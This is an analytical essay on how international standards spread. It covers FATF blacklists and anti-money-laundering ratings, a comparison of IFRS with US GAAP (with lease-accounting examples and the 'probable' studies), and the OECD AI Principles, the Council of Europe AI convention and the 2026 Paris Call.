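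These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The FATF updated the technical ratings whenever a country passed a missing law, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations, some of which were eight years old. Follow-up reviews raised the share of countries with good ratings on Recommendation 1 from just over half to 75 per cent. The two scales also measure different things, and "substantial" effectiveness may be harder to reach than "largely compliant" law. An honest government can rate poorly because it has too few prosecutors or faces unusually skilled criminals.

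The problem of dates does not arise in the current round, because the FATF has so far published both ratings from the same visit. The table counts the good ratings in the list that the FATF (2026) updated on 26 May.

| Country | Technical compliance (of 40) | Effectiveness (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
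| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Together the seven countries earned good ratings on 93 per cent of the technical tests and 56 per cent of the outcomes. The gap is smaller than before, but the group is small and mostly rich, so it is too early to credit the FATF with an improvement. Among countries with nearly complete laws, how closely those laws match the Recommendations barely predicts the results. Austria's laws match them as well as Latvia's do, yet Latvia did well on ten outcomes and Austria on three.

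### Morse: banks as the enforcers

The political scientist Julia Morse, a former FBI intelligence analyst, studied why so many countries passed laws against terrorist financing so quickly. The number of countries with strong laws on it rose from about 20 in 2009 to more than 100 in 2015. The FATF started its present system of lists in February 2010.

Morse's *The Bankers' Blacklist* compares when listed and unlisted countries adopted such laws. Almost every listed country had a strong law within 60 months, compared with roughly a quarter of the unlisted ones. The listed countries started behind, with no strong laws in 2009, but they overtook countries such as Germany and Brazil, which the FATF never listed.

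The FATF lists work through what Morse calls unofficial market enforcement. Regulators punish banks that fail to screen their customers, and once fined Standard Chartered $1.1 billion. Banks must scrutinize riskier customers more closely, but no rule specifies which countries are risky, so they turn to the FATF lists. When a country is listed, foreign banks delay its payments, charge more or withdraw. Its own banks, which seldom ask for more regulation, then lobby the government to pass whatever laws the FATF wants. In the Philippines, where many families live on money sent home by relatives abroad, the firms handling these payments pressed for reform. Countries that depended most on cross-border banking complied fastest, and *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) concludes that the lists significantly increased the number of states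 with such laws.

The comparison is weakened by how the FATF works. It chooses countries with poor laws, gives them a plan and deadlines, and draws considerable attention to them from other governments. Any of these could have sped up the passage of laws without help from the banks.

Economists have tested the financial part of the argument, with mixed results. In 2016 one group found that countries added to a grey list received up to 10 per cent fewer cross-border payments. But other researchers later repeated an earlier analysis of bank lending with more complete data and found no significant link between listing and any of four kinds of financial flow. They think banks rely more on specialist firms that report on individual customers, and that governments obey because they expect a penalty that rarely comes. If so, Morse could still be right about the effect on laws, because governments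 could still pass them out of fear of how banks would react.

Some governments have also written the lists into law. British firms must make extra checks on customers established in any black-listed country, and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) refers them to the FATF's list. The FATF can thus change what a British bank has to do, although it has no legal power. Until 30 June 2026 the duty covered a broader class of "high-risk third countries". It now covers only the black list, so any British bank that still avoids grey-listed countries does so by choice.

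### Sharman: why poor states adopt laws that do little for them

J. C. Sharman, a professor of international relations at Cambridge, has asked what poorer countries gain from anti-money-laundering standards. *Considering the Consequences*, a study by Sharman and Mistry for the Commonwealth Secretariat, compared the costs and benefits of the new standards in three small financial centres, including Barbados. The governments had adopted the standards mainly because they feared international blacklists, not because they expected to become more competitive.

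For his later book *The Money Laundry* (2011), Sharman tested the global standards by asking firms in many countries to sell him untraceable shell companies, which hide their owner and which the standards expressly forbid. He bought them without difficulty. The test is simple and hard to dispute, but it concerns one part of the system and its results are more than fifteen years old. The FATF's own figure of 9 per cent for ownership rules suggests that he had found a real weakness.

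Sharman concludes that the laws have few benefits and high costs, especially for poor countries. He gives three reasons for their spread. Powerful states threatened to blacklist countries that refused. Officials from poor countries then joined international networks of specialists, where they came to see the policy as normal. Finally, international banks began to treat a money-laundering law as a sign that a country was generally safe. A poor government could therefore find the policy "functionally useless but symbolically valuable", in the words of the publisher's summary of his book. In a passage that WealthBriefing quotes, Sharman calls it "a symbol of what all modern, progressive states must have".

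Anti-money-laundering systems are expensive, but they could help governments catch corrupt politicians. In *Corruption and Anti‐Money‐Laundering Systems*, Sharman and Chaikin (2009) point out that these systems give officials far more financial information to use for this purpose. Developing countries have mostly left that information unused, perhaps because the people who would have to order the investigations have the most to lose from them.

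Newer evidence is more favourable to the standards. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, separated the effect of evaluations from other changes by using differences in when countries were evaluated. Stronger policies cut trade between countries by 4 per cent on average, but raised foreign direct investment by 8 per cent. Trade fell much less where both partners had similar policies. Sharman's claim that there is little to gain looks too strong for countries that want foreign investors, though an average is weak evidence about Vanuatu.

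### Detail or threat

The timing suggests that the threat of being listed mattered more than the wording of the recommendations. The FATF issued its first recommendations on terrorist financing in October 2001, but governments passed few laws that met them over the next eight years. Most acted only after 2010, when the FATF began listing countries that failed to comply.

Detail still helped, because it made the threat of listing credible. Banks trust the lists partly because they are based on published ratings and numerical thresholds. A list of countries that members merely thought too lax would have looked political. A listed government also knows which law to pass to get off the list.

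The Basel accords spread just as widely without a blacklist, but countries outside the Committee chose the parts that suited them. The FATF grades all 40 Recommendations, and a government that skips the core ones risks being listed. So the threat of listing may have done more to make countries adopt the whole text than to make them adopt it at all.

Outside pressure did much less to improve results. A parliament can pass a law in a few months and an assessor can confirm it by reading the text, whereas convicting well-connected launderers takes years and can hurt the people in power. A government under pressure will naturally pass the law first. In some countries, weak enforcement afterward is the mock compliance that Walter described in East Asia. In others, the government is willing to enforce the law but short of staff, and the ratings don't distinguish between the two cases.

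### The FATF's replies to its critics

The FATF largely agrees with its critics about box-ticking. In its 2022 report, it complained that many countries take a "tick box" approach to new laws, and in its annual report for 2022–23 the FATF (2024) wrote that technical compliance "is not enough". In the current round, it evaluates countries more often, pays more attention to each country's main risks and gives each country a list of specific actions to complete afterwards.

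This moves the pressure towards results, but someone still has to define them. Morse notes that experts disagree on what an effective system looks like, and that good data on laundering do not exist. The FATF's president told her that the organisation would look more at how much criminal money countries recover. Malaysia's recoveries show the limits of that measure, as most came through one scandal and actions abroad. A target for convictions has a similar flaw, because prosecutors could meet it with small, easy cases.

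The criticism about poor customers is harder to answer. Morse describes Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, which can charge what it likes. For a time, no foreign bank would serve Vanuatu or Nauru. Money-laundering rules are only part of the cause, and the Basel III rules are another. The FATF replies that banks should judge customers individually and not abandon whole countries. ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026) reports that the FATF, in its June 2026 statement on Myanmar, likewise told governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or legitimate trade.

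But the FATF does not control the banks. A bank that keeps a customer in a poor country earns little and faces a large fine if it has misjudged the risk, so dropping the customer is cheaper. Black's warning that heavy penalties make firms avoid even conduct the regulator would allow fits this case well. Advice to use more judgement does not reduce the penalty.

Charities complain that governments use the rules on terrorist financing to control them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, ECNL (2026), collected cases from civil society groups in the Balkans, Central Europe, Central Asia and the EU's eastern neighbours, involving "foreign agent" laws and governments pursuing critics abroad. In 2023 the FATF responded to earlier criticism by rewriting Recommendation 8, on non-profit organisations, to ask for measures focused on the groups at real risk. Three of the seven countries in the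 new round were only partially compliant with it. A risk-based rule lets each government decide which charities are risky, so a government that wants to silence its critics can classify their charities as risky.

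## Company accounts: a principles-based and a rules-based code compared

The FATF can list countries, so it is hard to tell how much the wording of its Recommendations mattered. Company accounting allows a cleaner comparison, because two private bodies, neither able to punish a government, have written rival codes on the same subject. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in London writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which most accountants call principles-based. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American code, US GAAP, which most call rules-based. Each code consists of separate documents, called standards, on leases, revenue and other subjects.

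More than 140 jurisdictions require companies to apply IFRS, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body. No large economy other than the United States requires its companies to use US GAAP. This looks like the best evidence for the view that principles cross borders more easily than detailed rules.

### One lease under the older texts

A company can borrow money to buy a machine, or it can lease one. If it buys, its balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes) shows both the machine and the debt. Until 2019, if it leased, the balance sheet might show neither. Both codes treated a lease as a debt if it was really a purchase on credit. US GAAP called this a "capital lease" and IFRS called it a "finance lease". Any other lease was an operating lease, and the company reported the yearly rent as a cost and mentioned future payments only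 in a footnote. The codes differed in how they separated the two kinds.

| | US GAAP, from 1976 | IFRS |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | Any one of four tests makes it a capital lease | The lease transfers substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership |
| Length of the lease | At least 75% of the machine's useful life | "The major part" of its useful life, as an indication |
| Present value of the payments | At least 90% of the machine's value | "Substantially all" of its value, as an indication |
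| Ownership | The user becomes the owner, or may buy the machine cheaply | The same, as indications |

Suppose a company leases a machine for seven years at 159,000 a year, paid at the end of each year. The machine is worth 1,000,000 and lasts ten years. The present value of the payments is what they are worth today after allowing for interest. At 6 per cent, seven yearly payments of 1 have a present value of (1 − 1.06⁻⁷) ÷ 0.06, or about 5.58, so the lease payments have a present value of about 888,000.

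The lease covers 70 per cent of the machine's life, and the payments come to 88.8 per cent of its value. Both figures are below the American thresholds, so under US GAAP the company reports no debt for the lease. An accountant using IFRS has to ask whether the company has in substance bought the machine. Seven years is arguably the major part of ten, and 88.8 per cent is arguably substantially all of the value, so many accountants would record a debt of 888,000. If the company has equity of 1,000,000 and other debts of 1,000,000, its debts equal its equity under US GAAP but are 1.89 times its equity under IFRS if the lease is recorded as debt.

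At a rent of 162,000, the payments would be worth about 904,000, and the American company would have to record all of it. An extra 3,000 a year therefore adds about 900,000 of debt to its balance sheet. Companies and their bankers knew the threshold and wrote leases that fell just below it.

As Braithwaite's account would suggest, the FASB also had to keep drafting after it set numerical tests. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?* reports that by May 1979, less than three years after issuing the rule, the FASB had amended it four times, published six interpretations and drafted three more amendments. One difficulty was how to apply the tests to a few floors of an office building.

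*Lease accounting*, an article on the old rules, defends the thresholds, arguing that they gave consistent results across thousands of companies audited by firms ranging from very large to small. Critics pointed to the amounts missing from balance sheets. Davis Wright Tremaine (2010), a law firm, cited a New York Times estimate that a proposed reform would add about $1.3 trillion to the balance sheets of American public companies. But much of that sum may not have been evasion. The UCLA Anderson Review reports research by Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel, who found that companies chose operating leases mainly for business reasons. American bankruptcy law, for example, lets the owner of a machine on an operating lease avoid the court delays that other lenders face.

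For leases, at least, the two texts also seem to have differed less in use than on paper. In a 2012 staff paper on the reform, the IFRS Foundation noted that people often applied the dividing line "as a 'bright-line' in practice", meaning as a numerical cut-off. Henderson and O'Brien (2017), in *The standard-setters' toolkit*, tested whether the form of the standard mattered, using retail and transport companies in Australia, Canada, the UK and the United States over years in which Australia and the UK moved to IFRS. Neither an explicit duty to apply a principle nor the removal of numerical tests did much to increase the share of leases that companies treated as debt.

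In 2016 both boards largely abandoned the dividing line, and companies now put almost every lease of more than a year on the balance sheet under either code. American companies still sort leases into two kinds to decide how to spread the cost over time. The percentages are no longer compulsory, though the FASB accepts 75 and 90 per cent as a reasonable way to sort them. The boards had already issued nearly identical texts on revenue in 2014. The codes therefore differ most in their older parts.

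### Who adopted IFRS, who altered it and who refused

The total of more than 140 includes countries that altered the text. The EU adopted IFRS for listed companies but in 2004 left out parts of the standard on financial instruments, after banks, especially French ones, objected to its limits on accounting for hedges (transactions that offset a risk). One of those parts is still left out. In 2021 the EU also let insurers opt out of a requirement to group their contracts by year.

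China, India and Japan depart further from the original IFRS. India writes its own standards, which follow IFRS closely with listed exceptions. Japan lets companies choose IFRS, and in 2015 it introduced a modified version that hardly any company has used.

China rewrote its accounting standards in 2006 to match IFRS in most respects, but not on reversing write-downs. Under IFRS, a company that has written down the value of a factory must reverse the write-down if the factory's prospects recover. The Chinese standard forbids this, because Chinese companies had used such reversals to turn a loss into a profit and so stay listed on the stock exchange. The government accepted a foreign code that relies on judgement, but added a detailed rule where it did not trust companies to judge.

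The United States came close to adopting IFRS. From 2007 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, let foreign companies listed in New York report under IFRS without converting their figures. In early 2009 the country "appeared poised" to move its own companies to IFRS, according to *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (2009). But the SEC's staff ended their study in July 2012 without recommending the change, and the SEC has not taken it up since.

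The staff had found little support for giving a foreign body authority over American accounts. Many loan contracts and laws referred to US GAAP, and changing them would have been expensive. IFRS had little guidance for some industries, countries applied it unevenly, and the IASB relied on large accounting firms for some of its funding. Only the complaint about missing guidance concerned the form of the code. The others concerned cost, control and enforcement, and would have applied to a foreign code of detailed rules too.

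### What "probable" means in different countries

Many requirements in IFRS depend on words that express probability. A builder, for instance, had to report the whole expected loss on a contract as soon as a loss became "probable". If accountants in different countries take that word to mean different likelihoods, the same text leads to different accounts. Timothy Doupnik and Martin Richter tested whether they do by asking accountants to put a percentage on such words.

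Doupnik and Richter, in *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions*, which began as a working paper in 2000, compared American accountants with accountants in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. The Americans rated 16 expressions from the international standards in English. One group of 109 German speakers rated the official German translations, and another group of 62 rated the English originals. Differences between the Americans and the German speakers who read English suggest an effect of culture, and differences between the two German-speaking groups suggest an effect of translation.

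The two groups reading English differed significantly on nine of the 16 expressions, and the German speakers gave lower figures for seven of those nine. "Virtually certain" meant 91.75 per cent to the average American but 86.24 per cent to the average German speaker reading English. German speakers reading the translation, *so gut wie sicher*, put it at 91.87 per cent, so the two effects cancelled out for that expression. The translators had also been inconsistent, translating "likely" with two different German words.

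For "probable" itself, the American figure did not differ significantly from the figure for either German translation. Doupnik and Richter also asked what range of chances the word covers. Americans gave a range 15.9 points wide, German speakers reading German 16.8 points, and a small group of 34 German speakers reading English 22.4 points. German, Austrian and Swiss accountants answered almost alike, which suggests that a common language and training mattered more than a common government.

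In a later study, Doupnik and Richter placed the words inside extracts from the standards, and other researchers repeated the study elsewhere. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probability Expressions Used in the IAS/IFRS* (2009), a study of Portuguese auditors, collects the results. The figures show how likely an event has to be before the average accountant calls it "probable".

| Accountants | When reporting a loss | When reporting an asset |
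|---|---|---|
| United States, 2004 study | 74.1% | 71.6% |
| Germany, 2004 study | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| United States, 2006 study | 71.6% | 72.0% |
| Brazil, 2006 study | 73.2% | 76.6% |
| Portugal, 2009 study | 64.6% | 75.0% |

If a builder sees a 70 per cent chance that a contract will lose money, on these averages a German accountant would report the loss now and an American would wait. The Portuguese auditors were the most cautious, because they were quick to report a loss and slow to report an asset.

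These gaps are real but modest. The two American samples differ by 2.6 points on losses, which is large relative to the 6.3 points between Americans and Germans. Only 29 Portuguese auditors gave usable answers, and the statistical tests treated the averages from other countries as exact, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The Portuguese auditors' answers on losses also ranged from 50 to 95 per cent, so two of them could easily be further apart than the average American and the average German.

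It is also unclear whether culture explains the gaps. Some of the difference may come from reading in a second language. Two experiments in *Foreign language effect in accounting uncertainty expressions* (2023) found that using a foreign language changed how people interpreted expressions of uncertainty. *The Interpretation Of In Context Verbal Probability Expressions*, by Salleh, Gardner and colleagues, compared Chinese and English accounting students at British universities and found that native culture and language made no significant difference. The students had the same teachers and textbooks, so the result fits Black's view that certainty comes from shared understanding. Accountants have far more of that understanding than the officials and engineers who must interpret new terms about AI.

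A standard can also make a vague word precise simply by defining it, without changing the rest of the text. The international standard on provisions, which covers such things as expected legal claims, defines "probable" as more likely than not, meaning any chance above 50 per cent. But that definition applies only to that standard, and US GAAP defines the same word as "likely", which accountants take to mean a good deal higher than 50 per cent. A company facing a lawsuit with a 60 per cent chance of loss may therefore have to record the expected loss under IFRS but not under US GAAP.

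### Whether precise rules invite aggressive reporting

Critics of US GAAP say that precise rules encourage companies to report aggressively, choosing the accounting treatment that makes them look best. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, tested this claim in two experiments with chief financial officers and other senior staff in the United States. Participants classified a hypothetical lease under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively and agreed with one another more.

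An independent and watchful audit committee (the directors who oversee a company's accounts) made executives more cautious under the precise standard but had no effect under the less precise one. Brattle's *How principles based accounting standards impact litigation* (2017), a consultancy paper, suggests that fear of lawsuits explains such findings. Executives can defend a decision in court by showing that it met a 90 per cent test, but without such a test they have to defend their own judgement.

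The finding may not hold outside the United States, or even everywhere within it. If the fear of being sued restrains executives, a principle should restrain them less in countries where investors rarely sue. A later experiment also found that the result depends on managers' incentives. In *Standard precision and aggressive financial reporting*, 135 experienced preparers of accounts faced a similar lease decision, with either short-term or long-term incentives. Among those with long-term incentives, the more precise standard led to less inflation of profits.

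Wan, Drum and Liu (2022), in *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees*, found that auditors charge less when a client's standards are more principles-based, particularly if the client is well governed. This runs against Kaplow's expectation that principles cost more each time someone applies them. However, part of the cost may fall on others, such as the company's own accountants, and would not show up in audit fees.

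### The same standards with different results

Field evidence suggests that incentives matter more than the text of the standards. Ball, Robin and Wu (2003), in *Incentives versus standards*, studied Hong Kong, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which took their accounting standards from British, American and international sources. Most accountants rated these standards above those of continental Europe and Japan, so companies in the four economies should have reported well if good standards produce good accounts.

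Ball and colleagues judged reporting by how quickly it reflected bad news. A company's share price falls soon after its prospects worsen, which gives a rough date for the bad news. If the accounts are honest, profits should fall at about the same time, but managers who want to hide a loss spread it over later years. Companies in the four economies reported losses no faster than companies in countries with supposedly weaker standards. Families controlled many of the companies in the four economies, and lenders and large shareholders could learn about problems privately, so few people with influence needed prompt public accounts. Ball and colleagues concluded that classifying countries by their standards alone is misleading. Share prices are a noisy measure of news in small markets, but the conclusion agrees with what Walter found in Malaysia and Thailand after the Asian crisis.

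The EU's adoption of IFRS in 2005 gave economists a much larger test. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting around the World* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2008) found that shares in 26 countries became easier to trade, on average, around the time IFRS became compulsory. When investors trust a company's accounts, they trade its shares more readily, and the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices narrows. But many governments had made other changes at the same time.

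Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013) tried to separate the causes in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*. They asked regulators, accounting firm partners and academics when 56 countries had made substantial changes to the enforcement of company reporting between 2001 and 2009, such as setting up a new supervisor or starting to review accounts without waiting for a complaint. They then followed share trading quarter by quarter.

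| Countries | What changed | Ease of trading |
|---|---|---|
| Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, UK | IFRS and enforcement together | Up by 18 to 23% |
| Other European countries | IFRS, without new enforcement at the time | Little evidence of a gain |
| IFRS countries outside Europe | IFRS alone | No gain, even with strong regulators |
| Sweden, Hong Kong, Turkey | Enforcement, some time after IFRS | Up around the change in enforcement |
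| Japan | Enforcement, without IFRS | Up |

Companies that had voluntarily used IFRS for years provide a further check, since the mandate barely changed their accounts. Their shares also became easier to trade, but only in the countries that had strengthened enforcement. In the five countries, the cost of trading the average company's shares fell by between $0.35 million and $1.5 million a year.

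Christensen and colleagues conclude that the move to IFRS was unlikely to have been an important cause of the gains. They are less certain about what was, because the reforms differed from country to country and may have come with other changes, such as in the supervision of auditors. They also could not rule out that enforcement works only once good standards are in place. Japan, which gained without IFRS, already had a developed code of its own, so its case doesn't settle that question. The study does show that a country with a capable government could adopt all of IFRS and see no measurable benefit in its markets.

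### Why IFRS spread

A 2002 EU law required listed companies to use IFRS from 2005. It brought in 25 countries and gave their neighbours and trading partners a reason to follow. The total of 140 therefore overstates how many countries separately judged principles to be better than rules.

Investors were another reason to adopt IFRS. In slides from May, the IFRS Foundation (2026) argues that adoption attracts more foreign analysts and investment and lowers the cost of capital. The Foundation has an interest in saying so, and the enforcement study casts doubt on the general claim, but the Foundation's figures on Switzerland are useful. Swiss companies can choose between IFRS, US GAAP and a simpler national code. Most companies with a market value above 6 billion francs avoid the national code, but many smaller ones use it. Below 4 billion francs, the choice makes little difference to how many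 analysts follow a company. Large companies thus appear to choose an international code because international investors know it. That would be an equally good reason to choose a code of detailed rules that those investors knew.

Governments also had no neutral alternative to IFRS. An American board writes US GAAP for American courts and companies, and a country that adopted it would have no say in amendments. The IFRS Foundation lets adopting countries take part in consultations, draws its trustees from several continents and has offices in Beijing, Frankfurt and Tokyo as well as London. The SEC's staff had worried about ceding control to the IASB, and other governments had far more reason to worry about ceding it to the United States. Nobody has offered the world a neutral code of detailed rules, so it is unknown how one would have fared against IFRS.

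The labels are open to dispute. Katherine Schipper, then a member of the FASB, argued in 2003 that American standards are derived from principles but look like rules because of their many exceptions and detailed guidance. The 2014 revenue standard is part of US GAAP, yet *Principles versus rules based standards* (2024) treats it as a move to principles, and finds that the quality of accounts improved after companies adopted it. IFRS, meanwhile, runs to thousands of pages, including worked examples, and has a committee that issues interpretations.

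The IFRS Foundation promotes the code to governments as an "off-the-shelf" solution that spares them the cost of writing their own, which is the usual attraction of copying detailed rules. The 140 jurisdictions adopted a finished code that leaves room for judgement at particular points and has a permanent staff in London to maintain it.

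## The OECD AI Principles and the AI agreements built on them

In May 2019 the OECD, which had published the privacy guidelines of 1980, adopted a Recommendation on AI, the first agreement between governments on the subject. It is about four pages long and built around five general principles. Nobody enforces the principles, but diplomats and legislators have drawn on them ever since.

### What governments agreed to in 2019

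More than 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and other groups met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 to draft the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Under its five principles, AI should serve inclusive growth and well-being, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be safe and secure, and have people who are accountable for it. Five further recommendations ask governments to fund research and prepare workers for change, among other things.

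Under the OECD's safety principle, AI systems should work properly in normal use, foreseeable misuse and other adverse conditions, and should not pose "unreasonable" safety or security risks. The text doesn't specify how much risk is reasonable, who should test a system or what happens to a developer whose system falls short. In May 2024 ministers added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. This is more specific, but it applies only "as appropriate", so each country still decides which systems need such mechanisms.

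An OECD recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force, though adherents are expected to do their best to follow it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) counts all 38 OECD members and eight other countries as adherents. China and Russia are not among them, but both accepted most of the text in June 2019, when the leaders of the G20 group of large economies welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. The G20 version supports the five principles, in nearly the same words, but only "takes note" of the recommendations to governments. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia thus endorsed a text under which AI developers should respect "human rights and democratic values".

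UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, produced a longer text that reached more countries. Its 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. Golpayegani and colleagues describe it as a consensus of all recognised countries, which is a slight overstatement, since the United States had left UNESCO by then. The Recommendation is voluntary, but it includes a quite specific provision that governments and companies should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. That specificity did not stop police in China, which adopted the Recommendation, from continuing to use facial recognition on a huge scale.

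### How the definition of an AI system travelled

The definition of an AI system is the part of the OECD text that spread most exactly. The current version defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". In November 2023 the OECD replaced the 2019 version's "real" with "physical", for clarity and to match other international texts. The same revision made clear that the definition covers systems that generate content. Whether a law uses "real" or "physical" helps to show which version the legislature used.

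| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "real or virtual environments" |
| US National AI Initiative Act, January 2021 | "real or virtual environments" |
| OECD, November 2023 | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Council of Europe AI convention, May 2024 | "physical or virtual environments" |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | "physical or virtual environments" |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, December 2024 (in translation) | "real and virtual environments" |
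| California's law on the most capable models, September 2025 | "physical or virtual environments" |

The G20 adopted the OECD's principles without its definition of an AI system. UNESCO declined to set a definition, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. South Korea's drafters combined two versions of the OECD's definition, keeping the word "real" from 2019 and describing AI systems as adaptive, as the 2023 revision does.

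The most copied sentence in the OECD principles is the definition of an AI system, which is also the sentence most like a detailed rule. It settles in advance which systems a law covers, and officials can copy it whole, much as legislators abroad copied the GDPR's list of lawful bases. It is also easy to adopt, because a definition by itself requires nobody to do anything. But it is less precise than it looks. Its scope depends largely on the word "infers", and in February 2025 the European Commission had to publish guidelines explaining which software infers and which merely calculates.

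### A treaty that leaves the means open

The Council of Europe, which had turned privacy principles into a treaty in 1981, tried to do the same for AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join.

A state that ratifies the treaty must "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to a list of principles, including transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It must also have some way of assessing the risks of AI systems, and must give people whose rights an AI system has harmed a means of redress. The measures can be laws, administrative practice or something else, and because a state may "maintain" measures, its government can decide that existing law is enough. The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to firms acting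 for them. For all other firms, the state must say whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose.

Three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show how much room the convention leaves states in regulating private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them. The EU will too, through its own AI Act, so European firms should notice little difference. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures but did not name them. States also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. No court hears complaints under the convention, and the parties report to a conference of their own representatives.

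The Council of Europe's AI convention places duties only on states, so a company cannot breach it. No state is bound yet either, because the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, but only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

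The signatures are also concentrated in one region. Fifteen of the 20 states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No African country has signed, and Uruguay is the only signatory from Latin America. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations but have not signed. This may change, since the 1981 privacy convention took decades to attract its eight members from outside Europe. So far, though, the treaty has not been as easy to join as one would expect, given that it lets governments choose how to carry it out.

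Some governments have preferred to write their own principles. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), Okolo and Raji object that frameworks such as the OECD's are gaining ground without most of the "Global Majority", by which they mean the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania. The 55-member African Union endorsed an AI strategy in July 2024 that shares some language with European texts but sorts risks differently. The strategy has one category for environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies, and another for risks to African values, such as the loss of native knowledge.

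A Nigerian bill on AI, by contrast, includes human rights, transparency, fairness and accountability but omits sustainability and inclusive growth, which come first in the OECD's list. Supporters of principles could cite both the African strategy and the Nigerian bill as proof that countries can adapt general ideas to their own circumstances. But the strategy is not binding, and Okolo and Raji judge that the bill lacks comprehensive legal requirements.

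### Eleven rulebooks under five headings

Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation around the world, has measured how far countries agree once they move from principles to requirements. Its researchers read 11 AI rulebooks from Argentina, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea and the United States paragraph by paragraph. They labelled each provision with one of 74 kinds of requirement, such as a duty to watermark AI-generated content, and assigned each kind to one of the five OECD principles. They published the first results in April 2024 and the full report, *The Anatomy of AI Rules* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024), that June.

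The seven jurisdictions look fairly alike at the level of principles. *Governments prioritise different OECD AI Principles* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024) found that all of them devoted a large share of their requirements to accountability, more than 40 per cent in the EU and more than 30 per cent in the United States. Each devoted about 20 per cent to safety. China devoted more than 30 per cent to fairness, the highest share of any jurisdiction.

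The jurisdictions have much less in common in their specific requirements. Of the 74 kinds of requirement, which occur 744 times in all, only three appear in all seven jurisdictions: data protection, non-discrimination and the disclosure of technical documentation. None of these is a testing requirement. More than a third of the 74 appear in just one or two jurisdictions. Data protection and non-discrimination belong to fields of law much older than AI rules, and privacy laws had already spread data protection requirements to most of the world.

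Even when governments share a requirement, the details can differ. Several require watermarks on AI-generated content, for example, but for different types of content. A company that sells in all of those countries has to learn each version.

Both the broad agreement and the detailed disagreement in these figures depend partly on the study's method. The coders placed every requirement under one of the OECD principles, so almost any law about AI would have counted as implementing them. A duty to label AI-generated images, for example, counts as transparency whether the government wants to protect shoppers from fraud or to keep control of public debate. Finer categories also produce fewer matches. All seven jurisdictions agree when there are five categories, but they share only 4 per cent of 74, and with several hundred they might share none. The study gives good evidence that agreement shrinks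 as texts become more specific, but the 4 per cent figure depends on how finely the coders divided the requirements.

AI law has also changed since mid-2024, so a repeat of the exercise would start from a rather different set of texts. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, although some of its duties for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027. South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024. Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025. President Trump revoked the main American executive order on AI the same month, and American lawmaking on AI has since shifted towards states such as California. China began to require labels on AI-generated content in September 2025.

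### The agreements of 2026

In 2026 governments turned their attention to the most capable AI models. On 21 September leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems. France was not among them, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed.

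The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories on 9 November as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Canada's text names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need immediate results, and the Dutch text adds "verification".

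The Paris Call is more specific than the OECD Principles, but most of its promises come with a qualification.

| Subject | What signatories promise | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build fail-safe mechanisms to stop their models, including in training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control" |
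| Safety standards | Everyone will ensure strict compliance with them | Only those that national authorities have established or recognised |
| Test results | Signatories will publish their findings in a common format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
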